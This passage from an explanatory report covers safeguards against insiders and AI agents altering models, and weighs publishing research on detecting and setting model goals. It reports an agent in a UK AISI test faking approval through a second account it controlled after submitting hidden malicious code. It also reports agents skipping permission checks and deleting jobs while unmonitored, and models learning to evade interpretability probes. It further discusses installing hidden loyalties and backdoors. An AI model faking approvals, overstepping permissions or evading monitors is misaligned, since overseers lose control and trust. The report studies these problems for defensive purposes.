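Forethought likewise recommends security that holds against senior executives. The simplest rule would be that nobody, however senior, can override the approval process. Companies will object that they need to act quickly in an emergency, but they could let any authorised person act alone to shut a model down or restore an earlier approved version, while requiring several approvals to deploy a new version. A harder problem is that an executive who can't overrule the approvers may be able to replace them.

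Outside key holders would make this less useful. A company can split its private key into shares so that nobody can sign a model alone. Suppose there are five shares, any four are enough to sign, and people outside the company hold two. The three insiders can't approve a change without at least one outsider, even if the chief executive appointed all three. The outsiders would need enough access to judge what they were signing, or they would have to take the company's word for it.

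Independent auditors could provide that judgement. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to unpublished material, and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. METR had no power to stop a release, but an auditor would have that power if it held a share of the signing key that the company needed in order to sign.

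Government evaluators could also have legal authority, and a chief executive could not dismiss them. But they would be a poor safeguard against a head of state who wanted to control the model. Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators deeper access inside the company. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support such work, including how to fund evaluators and protect their independence.

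A government that buys AI has more direct influence. Buying from several companies limits the damage that one compromised model can do, and Forethought also suggests making safeguards a condition of purchase. For example, a defence ministry could refuse any model without hardware attestation and signatures from outside key holders. This could make the safeguards worth building, though it would not protect a supplier's other customers.

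These measures take time and reveal secrets. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their measures would slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, although that effort covered much more than access to weights. Every outside evaluator is also another person who might leak valuable research. Publishing a hash takes almost no time and reveals almost nothing, but letting an auditor repeat parts of the training could mean sharing the company's data and methods.

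### When AI agents make the changes

Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people, so companies have a strong incentive to let AI systems approve one another's work.

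Two copies of the same model should not count as two independent approvers. If there is a 2% chance that the model has a secret loyalty, there is a 2% chance that all its copies have it, however many a company uses. An executive who can order every employee to approve creates the same problem. Models from different companies would be more independent, though a company might not want a rival's model examining its work.

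Agents might also fake an approval. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent with internet access submitted code with a hidden malicious component to a real software project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. A company should therefore tie each approval to a verified person, for example with a physical security key, and keep that key out of its agents' reach.

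Some agents have run without any monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs running there. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these agents, and the company found out only because of the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks. If an agent had quietly edited a model's weights instead, there might have been no damage for people to notice.

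People can't review every change that 30,000 agents make, but companies release new models far less often than they change code, and people still make the final decisions about releases. A company could therefore require several people to approve any change to a deployed model's weights or prompt, or to the approval system itself, while letting agents do most other work without waiting for approval.

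## Should research on reading and setting goals be pursued, restricted or withheld?

Signatures and approval rules limit who can change a particular model, but not who knows how to change one. Researchers and their funders must first decide whether to develop methods for reading and setting goals, and whom to tell about them.

### Three policies

The most open policy is to pursue all of this research and publish it freely. Models may already have goals that nobody intended, and some older ways of checking them are getting weaker. Lindsey notes, for example, that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Openness also lets outsiders do work that would be impossible if a model's training data were secret. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's fully open training materials to trace unwanted behaviour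 to individual training examples and test fixes. The research also has benefits beyond safety. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, and that scientists struggle to learn from AI predictions about DNA and proteins when they can't interpret them.

A more cautious policy is to build and publish detection methods first, and restrict methods that set goals until detection works well. Otherwise, someone could install a loyalty before a detector exists, and it could spread to later models. Hobbhahn's preference for broad vaccines over gain-of-function research supports this policy. The policy would encourage work like Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward and describes probes that detect it in real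 time. But a developer who detected a dangerous goal would still need a way to remove it.

The most restrictive policy is to hold back any work, including work on detection, if the harm from its misuse would outweigh its benefit. Nobody can withdraw a method once others have copied it. A few discoveries probably account for most of the harm and most of the benefit, so a long run of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. The policy is hard to apply because someone has to predict a result's effects before publication, when people understand it least.

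### Comparing the benefit with the harm

If the two dangers are equally bad, the choice has a simple form:

net benefit = fall in the risk of accidental misalignment − rise in the risk of deliberate misuse

Both terms include only what the research adds to what would happen anyway. If an executive could already install a hidden loyalty through ordinary training, publishing a goal editor does not add that part of the risk.

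Suppose researchers have built a goal editor and must decide whether to publish it. The editor would lower the chance that a model with an accidental goal causes a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, a benefit of 2 percentage points. There is also a 10% chance that someone tries to install a hidden loyalty in a leading model. With the editor, such an attempt has a 30% chance of causing an equally serious catastrophe. The table shows two possibilities for how the attempt would go without the editor. All the numbers are invented.

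| | Training works nearly as well as the editor | Training works much less well |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the editor | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of success with the editor | 30% | 30% |
| Rise in misuse risk | 10% × (30% − 20%) = 1 point | 10% × (30% − 5%) = 2.5 points |
| Fall in accidental risk | 2 points | 2 points |
| Net benefit | 1 point | −0.5 points |

The researchers should publish the editor if existing training can install a broad loyalty nearly as well, and withhold it if not. The benefits and risks of publishing balance when the chance of success without the editor is 10%. The published poisoning experiments produced only fixed responses and fairly simple preferences, which favours a figure below 10% for now. Anthropic's success in teaching models broadly better values suggests that the figure could rise.

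However, better training would not necessarily strengthen the case for publishing the editor, because developers could also use that training to correct accidental goals. Suppose training works nearly as well as the editor for installing loyalties and also lowers the accidental risk from 10% to 8.5%. Publishing the editor would then reduce that risk by only another 0.5 percentage points while still adding 1 point of misuse risk, so the researchers should withhold it.

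The decision also depends on what other groups would do. If there is an 80% chance that someone else would soon publish the same method, both terms shrink to a fifth. The net benefit goes from 1 point to 0.2, or from −0.5 to −0.1, so the decision matters less but the answer stays the same. The answer might change if the other group would keep the method private, because that group's leaders could misuse it whether or not the researchers published, but outside auditors might learn how it works only from the publication.

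### What carries over from the 2023 debate

In 2023, AI safety researchers argued about whether to publish interpretability research, but mainly because it might speed up AI capabilities. *Interpretability externalities case study* (2023) examined one example, a December 2022 paper called "Hungry Hungry Hippos", or H3. It proposed an alternative to attention heads. The computing that attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, n, while H3's method grows as n log n. For a text of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants, the difference is large:

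n² = 100,000,000
n log₂ n ≈ 133,000

The H3 paper credits Anthropic's work on induction heads as an inspiration. Induction heads are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

The case study presented H3 as unlikely to bring advanced AI much closer, but as evidence that the danger was real. In the comments, Lawrence Chan was less concerned. As far as Chan knew, no capability advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. But Chan noted that so few advances last that each case provides little evidence, and that a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

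This record is less reassuring about hidden loyalties, because a method for installing one has to work in only one important model. A new design, by contrast, has to keep working in much larger models and do better than simply adding more computing power.

Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, advised researchers to choose safer subjects, or to share risky results only with selected people. They compared such results to smallpox, which was gone by 1980 but is still kept in highly secure laboratories in case scientists need samples, perhaps to respond to an attack. They called the analogy imperfect, and it is weaker still for goal editing, because an employee can memorise a method, which can't then be counted or taken back like a vial. Entrusting the results to the leading AI companies, the obvious choice, is also risky because their own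 leaders might misuse them.

Some of the 2023 advice could even increase the risk of misuse. Shovelain and Mckernon thought that studying an AI's values was much safer than studying its plans, because knowledge of its plans could help make it a better planner. A commenter on the H3 case study similarly urged researchers to focus on models' values and how to influence them. This advice is sensible if the danger is faster AI progress, but someone installing a loyalty would want exactly this knowledge of values.

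Their concern about who would continue the work does apply here too. If cautious researchers leave the field, companies may do the same work with less care. Shovelain and Mckernon suspected the effect would be small, because commercial researchers already far outnumbered those concerned with safety.

### Whether reading can be separated from setting

Publishing detection first works only if methods for reading goals don't also reveal how to set them. For a probe, the two are very close. A probe's score is w · x, where x is the model's activation and w is the probe's list of weights. Adding a multiple of w to the activation always raises the score:

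w · (x + cw) = w · x + c(w · w)

A linear probe scores a model's activation x by taking its dot product with a weight vector w. If w is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (1, 2), the score is 2.2. Adding 3w to x changes the activation to (2.8, 4.4) and raises the score to 5.2. Anyone who has built such a probe therefore also has a direction to try for steering the model.

A higher score does not necessarily change what the model does, because the direction may represent something that accompanies a behaviour without causing it, like the desperation features that had no effect in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Other detection methods provide no direction, as the table shows.

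| Method | What an auditor learns | What an installer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a file's hash | Whether the weights have changed | Nothing |
| Swapping names in paired tests | Whether the model favours a particular principal | A way to check whether the loyalty shows |
| Diff Mining | Which words the new version has come to favour | A way to check whether the loyalty shows |
| Probe | Whether activations lean in a particular direction | The same check, and a direction to try for steering |
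| Changing a suspected goal and watching the effect | Whether the goal causes the behaviour | A way to change the goal |

Researchers could publish the methods in the first three rows without giving an installer much direct help. The last row is the hardest to fit into this policy, because the best evidence that a goal causes a behaviour comes from changing the goal. Auditors would probably need some of the restricted methods to do their job well.

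Developers can also use a detector to help set behaviour by rewarding a model during training whenever the detector gives the result they want. This changes the weights even if nobody knows where the behaviour is stored.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire has turned this possibility into a research programme. In the February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes current training as expensive guesswork in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. Intentional design would let them see what each training example is about to teach the model and choose which parts of it to accept. McGrath compares the change to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

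The essay's example is a text that solves a simple mathematics problem in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts improves a model's mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate these effects, researchers calculate a number for each feature in a sparse autoencoder:

effect on a feature = average over the text of s × (d · g)

Here s and d are the feature's strength and direction, as before, and g is the gradient, which measures how changes in the activation would affect the training loss. Suppose g is (0.5, 0.4) on some token. For a mathematics feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 2, the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For a pirate feature with direction (0, 1) and strength 3, it is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Ignoring signs, this token would affect the pirate feature slightly more.

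Deleting the part of the gradient that teaches a model to write in a pirate style fails, because the model learns the style another way. McGrath writes that other algorithms can avoid this, although they have so far shaped only fairly simple behaviours. Eventually, a language model with a written constitution might examine every training example and decide which lessons the model being trained should keep. The long-term aim is to specify "arbitrary complex compositional computations and behaviors", which would come close to goal editing.

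The argument for this research is that developers have too few options if they can detect a problem but not repair it. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* recalls that OpenAI's expert testers thought a sycophantic version of ChatGPT seemed "off" before its release. Better tools might have helped them find the cause, and Goodfire wants such tools to help fix it too. But whoever wrote the constitution for intentional design would control what the model learned. For example, a company's leader could tell the system to keep lessons that favoured the leader and discard the rest.

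Most published criticism concerns a different danger, which is that developers who train a model using an interpretability tool may spoil a test they need later. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong post by Satya Benson, describes the programme as an apparent case of "The Most Forbidden Technique". If developers penalise a model whenever a tool detects bad thoughts, the model may learn to have those thoughts in a form the tool misses. However, Steven Byrnes argued in a comment on the post that linking interpretability to rewards could help make some kinds of AI safe, and compared this to the way compassion works in the human brain.

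McGrath accepts that simple versions have this problem but reports better results with a modified one. To reduce hallucinations, Goodfire used a probe to provide rewards, but ran it on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training can change the text that the copy reads but not how the copy represents it, which leaves fewer ways to fool the probe. Hallucinations fell, and the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. Surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

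McGrath also suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute and can run constantly, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. McGrath concedes that the tools may all fail together if they rely on the same assumptions. Outsiders would also have to hold the testing tools, because otherwise an executive could use both sets.

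Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended this research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). Nanda argues that nobody yet knows how easily training breaks interpretability tools, so researchers should find out. Keeping a probe fixed during training may do little lasting damage, since researchers can probably train a new one afterwards. Nanda worries more about repeatedly retraining the probe as the model trains, because this may produce a model that no probe can read.

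Nanda also expected that leading companies would not use these methods soon, because their training systems are hard to modify. One commenter disagreed, estimating that the changes would take a few days at most. Another warned that companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes harm. If so, publishing a promising method could lead companies to use it before anyone understands its risks.

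### Publishing the test without the recipe

Auditors need model organisms with realistic hidden loyalties to practise on, but publishing a full account of how to make one could help someone install a hidden loyalty for real. One researcher on secret loyalties has suggested publishing research on these models without describing how they were made.

A team could report what access its auditors had, how often they found the planted loyalty and how often they wrongly reported one, but leave out the training examples and settings that made the loyalty work. This would show defenders which audits fail without explaining how to reproduce the failure. Withholding these details would achieve very little for a backdoor that produces gibberish, because the methods are already public, but it would make more sense for a broad loyalty, which nobody has publicly shown how to build.

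If details were withheld, other researchers could not fully check the result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. The attempt to reproduce Anthropic's sleeper agents showed that details of construction can matter just as much for model organisms. Minder and colleagues could explain why their fine-tuned models were unusually easy to read only because they knew how narrow the training data was. A reader who did not know this might have thought the models were a realistic test.

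One compromise is to give the full recipe to a few independent teams, who would publish whether they could reproduce the result. The original team could also let other auditors query the model on a secure server. Releasing its weights would reveal more, because anyone with a clean version could compare the two and study what had changed.

### Who would keep the knowledge

Restricting publication would not restrict the companies that develop these methods. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion of Goodfire's $150 million funding round in February 2026, one critic objected to a business built on training against interpretability measurements. McGrath replied that Goodfire was highly unlikely to have leading AI companies among its main customers, and would support using such techniques in their largest training runs only after solving the problem of keeping tests independent.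 But McGrath would not promise to refuse these companies as customers, partly because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools. The critic thought that one of these companies would probably eventually buy Goodfire.

By November, Goodfire was much closer to one of them, OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) listed Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. That role concerns evaluation, so it doesn't contradict McGrath's reply. But The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also considered buying the company. A purchase would have brought some of the leading expertise on reading and shaping models inside a single developer.

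Outside assessors could keep knowledge from becoming this concentrated, but only if they have enough access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement fell short of the promise.

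Publishing detection methods first and restricting methods for setting goals therefore seems the best of the three policies for now, provided that independent auditors also receive the restricted methods. If only the developers have them, the policy would keep goal editing away from many people who could misuse it, but not from the executives who could misuse it most easily.
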